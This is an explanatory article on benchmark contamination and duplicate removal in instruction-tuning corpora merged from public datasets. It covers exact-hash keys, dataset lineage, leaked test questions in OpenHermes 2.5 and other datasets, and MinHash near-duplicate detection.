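# Benchmark contamination and duplicate removal in instruction-tuning corpora merged from public datasets

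## Instruction-tuning corpora, benchmarks and the kinds of duplicate

An instruction-tuning corpus is a collection of prompts paired with good answers, used to train a language model to follow instructions. Developers usually build one by merging public datasets rather than writing it from scratch. The makers of these datasets have often copied from one another, so the merged corpus tends to contain the same question several times. Some of the datasets also contain questions from benchmarks, the fixed tests that researchers use to compare models. Developers therefore remove repeated examples within the training data (deduplication) and training examples that match benchmark items (decontamination).

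### From pretraining to a training record

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. During pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in the lists of questions common on the web. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model further to reproduce the answers in an instruction-tuning corpus.

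Shen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *JetMoE*, a report on a cheaply trained open model, write the goal of this stage as finding the model π that maximises

Σ log π(y | x), summed over all records (x, y) in the corpus,

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer after that prompt. The prompt serves only as context. Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, an account of the data behind a family of Polish models, likewise calculated the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on the response alone.

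The sum includes every record, even if it duplicates another. If a corpus holds four copies of one record, that record's term enters the sum four times, which has the same effect as giving it four times the weight. A builder who has not noticed the copies applies this weight unintentionally. Pęzik and colleagues went through their corpus three times in training. On that schedule, a model would train on the answer in a record with four copies twelve times, compared with three times for a record without copies.

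A record for a chat model has up to three parts. The system text gives standing instructions, such as "You are a patient maths tutor." The user turn holds the request, such as "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in all?" The answer is the text the model learns to produce, here "She sells 24 in the afternoon, so 36 in all." Some records have no system text, and longer ones alternate several user turns and answers. Before training, software joins the parts into one string using a chat template. Ollama (2023), a service for running open models, lists a template for the OpenHermes 2.5 model in which special markers open and close each part, and a label after the opening marker identifies the part as system, user or assistant. Two records can therefore contain the same question and still differ as strings, because only one has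 a system text or because different models wrote the answers.

### OpenHermes 2.5, a corpus made of other corpora

The main reason for merging datasets is cost. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) write in *Infinity Instruct* that the labour and computing needed to build a comprehensive corpus from scratch, at the scale that modern models need, are prohibitively expensive. They also warn that existing datasets have no guarantee of quality, that a random combination can make a model worse, and that finding good proportions takes expert knowledge and a lot of manual tuning. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), a comparison of more than 120 public fine-tuning datasets, most new open datasets still rework older ones, and data written entirely from scratch is scarce.

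The dataset behind the OpenHermes 2.5 model, which has the same name, is a good specimen. Its compiler, a developer known as Teknium, released it around 1 February 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described it as a 2-gigabyte file with over a million examples. Other language models wrote most of the text. Shen and colleagues list fifteen sources:

- general instructions and answers: Airoboros 2.2, CoT Alpaca GPT4, Evol Instruct, GPT4-LLM, GPTeacher, Unnatural Instructions GPT4 and SlimOrca
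- conversations with chatbots: ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena (in both cases only those with GPT-4) and Collective Cognition
- particular subjects: CamelAI's domain-expert sets, Glaive Code Assistant, Medical Tasks, MetaMath and Platypus

SlimOrca, at about 550,000 records, makes up roughly half of OpenHermes 2.5. It is a filtered version of OpenOrca, which combines questions from the FLAN Collection with worked explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The FLAN Collection gathers several earlier collections, among them the original FLAN, P3 and Natural Instructions. A question in OpenHermes 2.5 may therefore have been handled by four or five teams, each of which could have filtered it, reformatted it or given it a new answer. Platypus is another compilation, which Pęzik and colleagues describe as about 25,000 question-answer pairs drawn from eleven specialised datasets.

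The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) then merged OpenHermes 2.5 into Infinity-Instruct, the corpus that Li, Du and colleagues describe. BAAI's table of sources credits OpenHermes 2.5 with 855,478 of 7,449,106 rows, about 11%. It also lists 2,435,840 rows from FLAN and 690,138 from MetaMathQA, both of which are ancestors of OpenHermes 2.5. A FLAN question could therefore enter Infinity-Instruct directly or through OpenOrca, SlimOrca and OpenHermes. The table doesn't show how many questions entered both ways, because BAAI filtered its sources. Overlap can be large in other public corpora. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing the Roots* that it made up nearly half of the worst one they examined.

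### Three kinds of duplicate

The copies that accumulate this way differ from one another. Here is the baker's question again, with the forms a second copy might take.

| Kind | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in all? |
| Exact duplicate | a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. how many loaves does she sell in all? |
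| Near-duplicate | A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day? |
| Semantic duplicate (new framing) | Twelve people visited a museum before noon, and double that number came later. What was the day's attendance? |
| Semantic duplicate (translation) | Eine Bäckerin verkauft am Vormittag 12 Brote und am Nachmittag doppelt so viele. Wie viele Brote verkauft sie insgesamt? |

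An exact duplicate has the same text as another example, either as written or after a program standardises the formatting (here, capitalisation). A near-duplicate shares most of its wording with another example but is not identical to it. A semantic duplicate, such as a paraphrase or translation, poses the same problem as another example in different wording or a different framing, so a model that has learned one can solve the other.

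Near duplicates are judged by their wording, which can mislead. If the 12 in the original is changed to 15, nearly every word stays the same, but the answer becomes 45, and a model that has only learned "36" for this question gets it wrong. The museum question shares almost no words with the original, yet anyone who remembers the baker's solution can reuse it, including the number. Deciding what counts as "the same problem" takes judgement. A school textbook may have a page of exercises on "so many, and twice as many again", and most teachers would call those practice in one method rather than copies of one question.

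The kinds of duplicate also require different tools. A program finds exact duplicates by comparing strings. For near-duplicates, it can count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Semantic duplicates require an approximate way to compare meaning, such as embeddings or an LLM judge, both of which make mistakes that string comparison does not. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. An LLM judge is a language model that a researcher asks whether two texts are duplicates.

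### Benchmarks, contamination and memorisation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, is a set of elementary maths problems, and the scorer checks the final number. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 open-ended prompts with no single right answer, so GPT-4 judges each response against one of its own.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or equivalent items, in the training data. Semantic duplicates of test questions count as well as verbatim copies, but material that merely resembles a benchmark does not. Using a benchmark's training portion is not contamination either. GSM8K, like many benchmarks, has a separate portion that its makers intended for training, and Li, Du and colleagues openly used prompts from it to select maths data for Infinity-Instruct.

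This mostly happens by accident. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, a companion report from BAAI, observed that many public instruction datasets include questions from AlpacaEval and from MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. Merging datasets spreads such questions further. Platypus, for example, drew on eleven datasets, including TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems that is also used as a benchmark. OpenHermes 2.5 then drew on Platypus, and Infinity-Instruct drew on OpenHermes 2.5. Each builder took only part of the preceding source, so this chain doesn't prove that TheoremQA questions reached Infinity-Instruct. But someone who downloads Infinity-Instruct may not know that TheoremQA is among its ancestors.

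The worry about a leaked question is memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce training text or to answer from recall of a particular example. A correct answer to a leaked question looks the same whether it comes from skill or recall, just as an exam can't show whether a student who saw the paper beforehand is good at the subject.

### Deduplication and decontamination

Deduplication compares the training data with itself to find and remove repeated records. Without it, copied records get extra weight, training spends computing time on repetition, and the model has more chances to memorise particular answers. Decontamination compares the training data with the test data and removes overlapping examples from training, so that test scores aren't inflated by examples the model was tuned on. This may make the model slightly worse, because it discards usable training examples.

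Deduplication and decontamination can't replace each other. If a corpus contains every question in a benchmark exactly once, deduplication removes none of them, and the benchmark is worthless for evaluating a model trained on it. Decontamination, in turn, would leave a thousand copies of a harmless cookery question in the corpus, because no benchmark contains that question.

Searching a corpus for internal duplicates can also take far more comparisons than checking it against a benchmark. A corpus of a million records has about 500 billion pairs of records, while matching it against the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval takes about 800 million comparisons. The difference matters a great deal for slower methods, such as an LLM judge that reads both texts, but hardly at all for exact duplicates, which a program can find by sorting or indexing the texts without comparing every pair.

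Papers do not always distinguish deduplication from decontamination. In a short passage on "Deduplication and Decontamination", Li, Du and colleagues describe using embeddings to compute the cosine similarity between the instructions in Infinity-Instruct and those in open benchmarks. They apply one threshold, 0.3, to both "duplicates and contamination". But comparing training data with test data is decontamination, and it would not find two copies of a FLAN question inside the corpus. Elsewhere they mention a deduplication step for question-answering examples made from the same seed data, but they give no details of the matching. They also do not say whether 0.3 is a similarity or a distance, and the two readings would remove very different amounts of data. In the lineage study *Tracing the Roots*, Li and colleagues give a separate rule for each problem. They advise deduplicating immediately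 when the same source arrives by several routes, and excluding any benchmark whose questions an upstream dataset contains.

### What depends on the scores

Benchmark scores are the main evidence that most people have about a model. Companies use them to choose between models, researchers cite them in arguments about what models can do, and corpus builders use them to decide which datasets to include. Before assembling Infinity-Instruct, Li, Du and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Mistral-7B on each of three public datasets. Fine-tuning on OpenHermes raised its GSM8K score from 48.1 to 73.0, compared with 58.9 for the next best dataset. It also raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 14.0 to 41.5. They concluded that OpenHermes was the best of the three overall.

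That conclusion may well be right. OpenHermes 2.5 includes about 40,000 maths problems from MetaMath, and training on them should help a model solve other maths problems. But leaked test questions would also raise the scores, and the two causes cannot be told apart from the scores alone. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions, but a random tenth of the questions leaked and it answers all of those from memory. It scores 64%, which puts it ahead of a model that can solve 62% without any leaked questions. Real models do not recall every leaked question perfectly, so researchers have had to measure the actual gain by experiment.

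## Exact-match deduplication: open-instruct-v1 and 82 other public datasets

Exact-match deduplication takes the least computation of any way to clean a merged corpus, and it usually comes first. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each record and deletes any record whose hash matches an earlier one. In *MobileLLM-R2*, a Meta report on small models for phones, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) removed exact duplicates from their pretraining data by hash, then used embeddings to find looser matches. They searched across sources as well as within each one, because several sources came from the same web crawl and two contained Wikipedia. Together, the two steps removed 11.6% of the tokens.

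An instruction-tuning record has several parts, so whoever builds the corpus must decide which parts have to match for two records to count as duplicates. This decision affects the result far more than the choice of hash function. It doesn't arise for a pretraining document, which is a single block of text that a program can hash whole.

### The algorithm

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an exact deduplicator into CuratorKIT, an open-source Python library for preparing fine-tuning data. In simplified form, a deduplicator of this kind runs as follows:

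```
seen = set()
for record in all_sources:
    prompt, answer = convert(record)
    key = normalise(prompt) + SEPARATOR + normalise(answer)
    digest = sha256(key)
    if digest not in seen:
        seen.add(digest)
        keep(record)
```

The `convert` step gives every source the same fields under the same names. One public dataset may store a record as an instruction and an output, and another as a list of chat turns. By default, CuratorKIT inspects the first ten rows of a source and compares the column names with more than 60 common variants, so that "question", "query" and "human" all become the instruction. It also checks that the contents fit. A column named "conversations", for example, has to hold a list of turns, not a plain string. It standardises the speakers' names, so that "gpt" and "model" both become "assistant", and reports a confidence level, from high to unknown. Ten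 rows may not be enough for a dataset that was itself merged from others, since the format could change further down.

Conversion can require extensive repairs. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team fine-tuned an open model. The team merged 9.01 million records from 17 public datasets into one multi-turn schema, and wrote separate passes for individual sources to fix system prompts, answer suffixes, malformed reasoning tags and unfinished last turns. If only one of two copies of a record has a broken tag, their hashes differ and exact-match deduplication keeps both.

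Next, the program joins the chosen fields into a key, the text it will hash. For supervised fine-tuning, CuratorKIT uses the instruction and the output. For preference training, where each record has a better and a worse answer, it adds both answers. For GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt, it uses the instruction and all the sampled answers. The separator in the code above marks where one field ends. Without it, the prompt "ab" with the answer "c" would produce the same key as the prompt "a" with the answer "bc".

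Normalisation removes differences that the builder considers irrelevant. In Unicode, the standard for encoding text, the é in "café" can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same but consist of different bytes. CuratorKIT can convert text to NFC, a standard form that uses the single character. It can also strip HTML tags and reduce runs of spaces to one. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) gives a more aggressive recipe of NFKC normalisation, case folding, whitespace collapse and trimming. NFKC does what NFC does and also replaces variant characters with ordinary ones, such as full-width digits with normal digits. Case folding removes differences between capital and small letters.

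Aggressive normalisation finds more copies, but it can also merge different questions. NFKC turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "What is 5²?" becomes "What is 52?" Case folding makes "How many bits are in 1 Mb?" identical to the same question about 1 MB, although a megabyte has eight times as many bits as a megabit. Collapsing whitespace destroys the indentation that Python programs depend on. It is therefore safer to use the normalised text only for hashing and train on the original, as the code above does.

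CuratorKIT uses the hash function SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit digest. Changing a single letter produces a completely different digest. The digests of ten million records take up 320 megabytes, plus the overhead of the lookup table, and the program looks up each record once.

Two different texts could in principle have the same digest, and the program would then delete a record that has no copy. The risk is easy to estimate. A corpus of n records has about n²/2 pairs. If the hash has b bits and behaves like a random number, each pair of different texts collides with probability 1/2^b, so the expected number of collisions is

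n²/2 × 1/2^b = n²/2^(b+1).

For ten million records and a 64-bit hash, the expected number of collisions is about 0.000003. At 128 bits it is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵, which is negligible, so the 256 bits of SHA-256 are more than enough. A 32-bit hash would be a bad choice because it would produce more than 11,000 expected collisions.

Finally, the program keeps one record per digest. CuratorKIT writes every rejected record to a separate file, with the reason and the step that rejected it. This file is useful because a badly chosen key can delete thousands of good records without an error message.

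### Six records and three keys

The baker's question from the previous section shows how the key affects which records are removed. Suppose a merged corpus contains six records. Record 1 has the prompt "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in all?" and the answer "She sells 24 in the afternoon, so 36 in all." The table gives the other five records and the outcome for each when the program keeps the first copy it finds.

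| Record | Difference from record 1 | Raw hash of the whole record | Normalised prompt and answer | Normalised prompt only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None (the original) | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | None (byte-identical copy) | removed | removed | removed |
| 3 | Two spaces between the sentences of the prompt | kept | removed | removed |
| 4 | The answer is "12 + 24 = 36 loaves." | kept | kept | removed |
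| 5 | Same prompt and answer, stored as a list of chat turns | kept | removed | removed |
| 6 | The prompt is "A baker sold a dozen loaves before lunch and double that after. What was her total?" | kept | kept | kept |
| **Records left** | | **5** | **3** | **2** |

The two right-hand columns show the results when the program has converted all six records to one schema. If it normalised the text without converting the records, it would also keep record 5, and deduplicating on the prompt-and-answer key would leave four records.

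Record 6 remains under every key because it is a paraphrase, and exact matching treats a paraphrase as an unrelated record. Even a one-word change in the prompt is enough to keep a copy in the dataset. Finding these near-duplicates requires a method that measures overlap, such as MinHash, which the next section explains.

### What each key keeps or discards by mistake

Matching on a raw hash almost never deletes a record that the builder would want to keep, but it finds few duplicates. Different teams have usually handled the copies in a merged corpus, and each may have changed the spacing, the field names or the system text, which changes the hash.

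A normalised prompt-and-answer key finds those copies but keeps record 4, so the model trains on the baker's question twice. This can be intentional, since a second solution may show a different method. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), which describes a maths model, compared the question and response together (by n-gram overlap, not by hash) and deliberately allowed one question to have several correct responses. But a prompt-and-answer key misses a lot of repetition in corpora whose answers come from language models. Li and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Roots* that questions often stay the same through several rounds of reuse while new models supply the answers. Two models will hardly ever write a long solution in identical words. If a corpus contains the same FLAN question with one answer by GPT-3.5 and another by GPT-4, the key keeps both records.

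A prompt-only key would merge them, but it would also delete intentional alternative answers. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a fine-tuning dataset on normative questions in Islamic discourse. The dataset has 2,782 prompt–response pairs but only 2,546 different prompts, because annotators gave more than one response to some questions. A prompt-only key would delete 236 responses, or 8.5% of the dataset.

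Matching on the prompt alone does more damage when the prompt does not contain the whole question. "Summarise the document" is a different task for every document. For a set of questions about document images, *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* used a key that contained the question but not the image. The paper acknowledges that this can merge identical questions about different documents, though it hardly mattered here because the key removed only 16 of 23,000 records. The share of records removed varies enormously between datasets. For text records, the paper's key is the instruction plus any accompanying input, without the response. This key removed 34 of 182,822 records from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, but 25,465 of 118,278 (21.53%) from one part of opc-sft-stage2, a corpus of programming tasks. The count does not show how many of the removed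 records had an answer worth keeping.

A key that includes the answer can still leave out part of the prompt. Many datasets follow the format of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuning dataset, and put the passage that an instruction refers to in a separate input field. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention only the instruction and the output in their description of CuratorKIT's key for supervised fine-tuning. A key with only those two fields would merge two records that have the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" and the output "Positive", even if the reviews were different. A corpus with many classification tasks could lose thousands of records this way. Joining the input to the instruction before hashing prevents this.

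For chat records, the key should include the system text when it changes the correct answer to the user's question, for example by asking for replies in French. Including a generic system text such as "You are a helpful assistant" hides duplicates. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) uses a key that joins all the user's messages in a conversation, after lowercasing them and collapsing the whitespace. With such a key, a conversation that one source has cut off a turn early doesn't match the full version, even though most of the training text is the same.

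### Which copy survives

Which duplicate a program deletes doesn't affect the training text when the records have the same raw hash, but it can when they share only a prompt-only key, because their answers may differ. The order of processing then usually determines which answer the model learns. *Model-Aware Data Selection* keeps the first record with each key. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), a script stores answers in a dictionary keyed by instruction, so the last answer to a repeated instruction overwrites the earlier ones. Neither rule selects for answer quality. A builder who keeps the first copy can correct for this by sorting the sources beforehand so that the most trusted answers come first.

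The order also changes the apparent mix of sources. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) merged public maths datasets into a collection of about 250,000 problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for correct answers. They compared the problems as strings, ignoring whitespace, and kept one copy of each. They were surprised to find only 4,229 duplicates, less than 1% of the problems. Most involved Orca-Math (3,916 problems), which contains synthetic grade-school maths problems, and GSM8K (3,875), which contains human-written ones.

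Suppose that nearly all of these duplicates pair an Orca-Math problem with a GSM8K problem. If the program reads Orca-Math first, GSM8K loses about half of its 7,473 problems and Orca-Math loses none. If it reads GSM8K first, Orca-Math loses less than 3% of its 153,314 problems and GSM8K loses none. The corpus contains the same questions either way, but the number attributed to each source changes, which affects any later step that uses the source labels. For example, CuratorKIT can sample records so that each source makes up a chosen fraction of the corpus. If Orca-Math was read first, a builder who wants a fixed share of GSM8K has only about half as many GSM8K records to draw on.

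*Dataset Signatures* excludes every user text of five or more words that appears in more than one source, so it doesn't have to choose which source's copy to keep. That suits a study of how chat datasets differ, but in a training corpus it would remove the good questions that many dataset builders had picked.

### Tracing the ancestors of 83 datasets

Li and colleagues had to find out which public datasets descend from which before measuring how much exact duplication results from merging them. They started with 83 general instruction, maths, code and science datasets, chosen by downloads, likes and citations. They then built a system of AI agents, running on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 models, to read the documentation.

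The system begins with a dataset's README on Hugging Face, which hosts these datasets. One agent looks there for links to papers, blogs and code, and others fetch and condense the linked pages. Several tracing agents then work in parallel to list the dataset's sources. For each source, they record the type of derivation, a confidence score and the supporting evidence. They are instructed to leave out datasets that the documentation mentions only as benchmarks or for comparison. The system repeats the process for each source, and stops at datasets that have no documented ancestors or that date from before 2020. The finished graph has 430 datasets (nodes) and 971 links from a source to a dataset derived from it (edges).

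Another agent matches informal names to the official identifiers and discards impossible links, such as those where the source is newer than the dataset supposedly derived from it. People reviewed the links with low confidence scores. Li and colleagues give no error rate for the remaining links and acknowledge that the system cannot find sources that a dataset's makers never documented.

An earlier version of the graph in *OpenDataArena* started from 70 datasets and was similar in size, with 411 nodes and 941 edges. But the average maths dataset has 5.18 generations of ancestors in the earlier version and 2.92 in the later one. The difference may arise because the averages cover different sets of datasets, but neither number probably deserves much weight.

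A link in the graph also does not prove that any text passed from one dataset to the next. Li and colleagues distinguish five types of derivation, and only direct inclusion copies records unchanged. The others include rewriting the questions, having a stronger model write new answers, and generating new questions from old ones. Where the documentation is vague, the system may label a link as direct inclusion by default. The graph is therefore most useful for finding likely copies, which someone still has to confirm by comparing the records.

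### Redundancy in open-instruct-v1 and the other datasets

Li and colleagues made this comparison by hashing each complete record (instruction, input and output). By this measure, 17 of the 83 datasets had more than 1% redundancy. The table lists six of the ten datasets with the highest rates, those for which the study names a shared ancestor. The other four are OpenMathInstruct-2 (6.11%), Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT (19.89%), codeforces-cots (23.12%) and opc-sft-stage2 (27.96%).

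| Dataset | Redundancy | Ancestor reached by more than one path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| open-instruct-v1 | 46.48% | Self-Instruct, directly and through Alpaca |
| CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction | 8.00% | CodeAlpaca-20k, through two families of rewritten tasks |
| Fast-Math-R1-SFT | 5.30% | OpenR1-Math-220k, directly and through Light-R1-SFTData |
| Open-Omega-Forge-1M | 4.33% | APPS, through two NVIDIA datasets |
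| Light-R1-SFTData | 4.29% | NuminaMath-CoT and MATH, each through two datasets |
| OpenCodeReasoning | 3.92% | APPS, directly and through TACO |

Li and colleagues attribute the duplicate rate in open-instruct-v1 to the inclusion of both a dataset and its superset. The same happened in Fast-Math-R1-SFT, whose builders added both OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which already draws on OpenR1-Math-220k. A builder can't tell from the names that one dataset contains records from the other, and won't notice by checking only the immediate sources. Li and colleagues recommend leaving out OpenR1 if Light-R1 is already in the mix.

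The study does not explain how it calculates the 46.48% duplication rate, so it is unclear how much deduplication would shrink the corpus. If the rate counts only surplus copies, deduplication would leave about 54 of every 100 records. If it counts every record that has a duplicate, and the copies come in pairs, deduplication would leave about 77. The study also does not break the rate down by source, so it does not show how much of the repetition came through Alpaca.

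Overlapping upstream sources cannot fully explain these rates either. Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT has a redundancy rate of nearly 20%, yet Li and colleagues found no upstream source for it. Checking only the dataset's lineage would not have revealed these duplicates, which may have come from undocumented sources or from a model that generated the same examples more than once.

Most of the 83 datasets have low exact-duplicate rates. OpenHermes 2.5 is not in the top ten, so its rate is at most 3.92%, even though it has fifteen sources. Its builders may have already removed exact copies, or the low rate may reflect the strict key, which treats the same question with a new answer as a new record. Either way, the rates are a poor guide to how often questions repeat.

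The figures for opc-sft-stage2 show how hard it is to compare duplicate rates across studies. Li and colleagues found 27.96% with the output in the key, and *Model-Aware Data Selection* found 21.53% without it. On the same records, a key without the output finds at least as many duplicates, provided that it also normalises the text at least as much. The two studies must therefore have counted different records or defined the rate differently, and the 21.53% figure does cover only one part of the dataset.

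When Li and colleagues built their own corpus, they used a stricter deduplication rule than in their redundancy measurements. They took 31 datasets without known ancestors, about 8.7 million records, and filtered them by length and language. Because they wanted as many different questions as possible, they then kept one record per question, whatever the answer, and removed near-duplicates with MinHash. About 570,000 records remained. The questions in this corpus had a Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different kinds of item in a collection, of 452, compared with 438 for OpenHermes 2.5. They did not report whether a model trained on this corpus performs better.

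### Test questions that Caco-1.3M inherited

The same graph can show how benchmark questions spread into other datasets. Li and colleagues followed the paths leading out of five benchmarks and searched the datasets along them for exact copies of the test questions. For this search, they compared only the instruction and the input, so a test question paired with a new answer would still match.

| Benchmark | Share of its questions found in each dataset |
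| --- | --- |
| Omni-MATH (4,406 olympiad problems) | Skywork-OR1-RL-Data 96.80%, DeepScaleR 79.48%, Big-Math 57.97%, Caco-1.3M 37.95%, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled 28.94%, SYNTHETIC-2 23.01%, Fast-Math-R1-SFT 4.86%, Light-R1-SFTData 2.77% |
| TheoremQA (799 questions) | Open-Platypus 70.59%, MathInstruct 66.96%, OpenHermes 2.5 62.33%, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled 46.43%, OpenThoughts2-1M 8.89%, OmniThought-0528 4.38% |
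| SciBench (690 college science problems) | Open-Platypus 76.23%, OpenHermes 2.5 66.09% |
| LiveCodeBench (101 programming problems) | DeepCoder 88.12%, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled 44.55% |
| TruthfulQA (817 questions about common misconceptions) | UltraFeedback 99.27% |

Li and colleagues report 19 affected datasets, but the table covers 15 different datasets. It has 19 percentages because AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled appears three times and Open-Platypus and OpenHermes 2.5 appear twice each.

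The TheoremQA row confirms part of the chain in the previous section, because questions that Platypus took from TheoremQA also ended up in OpenHermes 2.5. Platypus contains 564 of the 799 questions, and OpenHermes 2.5 contains 498. If a model is fine-tuned on OpenHermes 2.5 and then tested on TheoremQA, most of the test questions were therefore in its training data.

Test questions got into Caco-1.3M less directly. Lin, Pei and colleagues wanted a large set of maths problems with answers that a computer could check (*Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning*, 2025). They collected 7,500 problems from MATH, 40,000 from DeepScaleR and 251,000 from Big-Math, and had a language model turn the solutions into Python programs. They trained another model on the programs that worked, and it wrote millions of new ones. A language model then turned programs into problems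 in ordinary language and solved them. Lin and colleagues kept about 1.3 million problems whose answer matched the program's output.

Omni-MATH is not among the named sources of Caco-1.3M, but DeepScaleR contains 3,502 of Omni-MATH's 4,406 questions and Big-Math contains 2,554. Exact matching found 1,672 Omni-MATH questions in Caco-1.3M. That is a little surprising, because a problem that a model reconstructs from a program should rarely match the original word for word, so the released dataset probably includes some of the original problems unchanged. It may also include reworded versions of other Omni-MATH problems, which an exact search would miss.

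Lin and colleagues did not test their models on Omni-MATH, so these matches do not directly affect their published scores. They matter to people who later use the data and run that test. *OpenDataArena* ranks datasets by fine-tuning models on them, and Omni-MATH is one of its nine maths benchmarks. The top-ranked maths dataset for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B was AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which contains 1,275 of the Omni-MATH questions. The leak may have made little difference to that ranking, which also depends on the other eight benchmarks. But the Omni-MATH score alone cannot show how well a model trained on that dataset handles new olympiad problems.

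Big-Math deliberately includes Omni-MATH. Albalak and colleagues started with 4,428 of its problems and kept 2,478 after filtering. They removed problems that matched any of 500 test problems from Omni-MATH or 500 from MATH, and treated the rest of Omni-MATH as training material. Li and colleagues treat all of Omni-MATH as a test set. Both conventions are reasonable, but they conflict when someone trains on Big-Math and then evaluates on the full benchmark. Reserving 500 problems also keeps them out of the merged data only if every other source omits them. Skywork-OR1-RL-Data contains all but 141 of the 4,406 questions, so it must include at least 359 of any 500 reserved.

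### Why deduplication leaves the test questions in

Deduplication would not have removed these questions, because it keeps one copy of each. The contamination rates in the table depend only on whether each test question occurs at all, so deduplication with the same matching rule does not change them.

DeepScaleR contains 3,502 of Omni-MATH's 4,406 test questions and Big-Math contains 2,554, so at least 1,650 must be in both datasets. Merging the two and deduplicating them perfectly will remove at least 1,650 surplus copies, but the corpus will still contain at least 3,502 different test questions, or 79% of the benchmark. The model will see the duplicated questions less often, which may weaken memorisation, but the benchmark remains contaminated.

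Li and colleagues' tables do not quite support their claim that contamination "inevitably cascades into downstream derivatives". They trace a path from TheoremQA through Platypus and OpenHermes 2.5 to WebInstructSub, and from there to DeepMath-103K and ScaleDiff-Math, but they list no measured rates for the last three. On another path, the contamination rate falls from 66.96% in MathInstruct to 8.89% in OpenThoughts2-1M. Selecting or filtering sources can evidently remove most of the test questions, although some may survive in reworded form.

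Deduplication leaves one copy of each duplicated record, so removing a benchmark item entirely requires decontamination. Chang and colleagues, whose 17 sources include AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, searched separately for text that overlapped with benchmarks and removed 4,187 records from their fine-tuning corpus. The search covered the benchmarks on which they planned to report scores, which did not include Omni-MATH or TheoremQA.

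## Near-duplicates: the Guru and OpenThoughts datasets

MinHash is the usual tool for finding near-duplicates, which exact matching misses. It reduces each text to a short numerical signature, and locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) then picks out the pairs worth comparing. MinHash was developed for web pages and works much less well on a ten-word question.

### From shingles to candidate pairs

The program first cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words or characters. "What is the largest city in the state of Texas?" has ten words and therefore eight three-word shingles, from "What is the" to "state of Texas". If another dataset has the same question with "biggest" instead of "largest", the three shingles containing that word differ and the other five match.

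Jaccard similarity, J, is the number of shingles that two texts share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The two Texas questions share five shingles and each has three of its own, so J = 5/11, or about 0.45. J ranges from 0 for texts with no shingle in common to 1 for identical texts.

Calculating J for all 500 billion pairs in a corpus of a million records would take too long. With MinHash, the program applies a hash function to every shingle in a text and keeps only the smallest value. In effect, the hash function puts the 11 different shingles of the Texas pair in a random order, so each is equally likely to come first. The two questions have the same minimum if one of the five shared shingles comes first, and different minima if one of the other six does, because only one question contains it. The probability that the minima match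 is therefore 5/11, which is J, and the same argument works for any two texts.

A single hash function shows only whether the two minima match, so the program uses k hash functions and estimates J as the share whose minima match. The standard error is √(J(1−J)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, used 64 hash functions, so its standard error is about 0.06 at J = 0.5.

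LSH then saves the program from comparing every pair of signatures. It divides each signature into b bands of r values and makes two texts a candidate pair if they agree on every value in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability J^r, and all b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The probability that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

To find the candidates, the program only has to group records that have identical values in at least one band. With 20 bands of 5 values, nearly every pair at J = 0.8 becomes a candidate, as do about half the pairs at J = 0.5 and one in twenty at J = 0.3. The table compares this setting with those of three pretraining corpora: *SomaliWeb v1*, the merged multilingual data in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), and the maths web pages in *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025). All the probabilities come from the formula.

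| Bands × values | Setting from | J = 0.8 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 × 5 | Example in the text | 0.9996 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 16 × 4 | *SomaliWeb v1* | 0.9998 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 14 × 8 | *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 20 × 13 | *Nemotron-CC-Math* | 0.68 | 0.002 | under 0.00001 |

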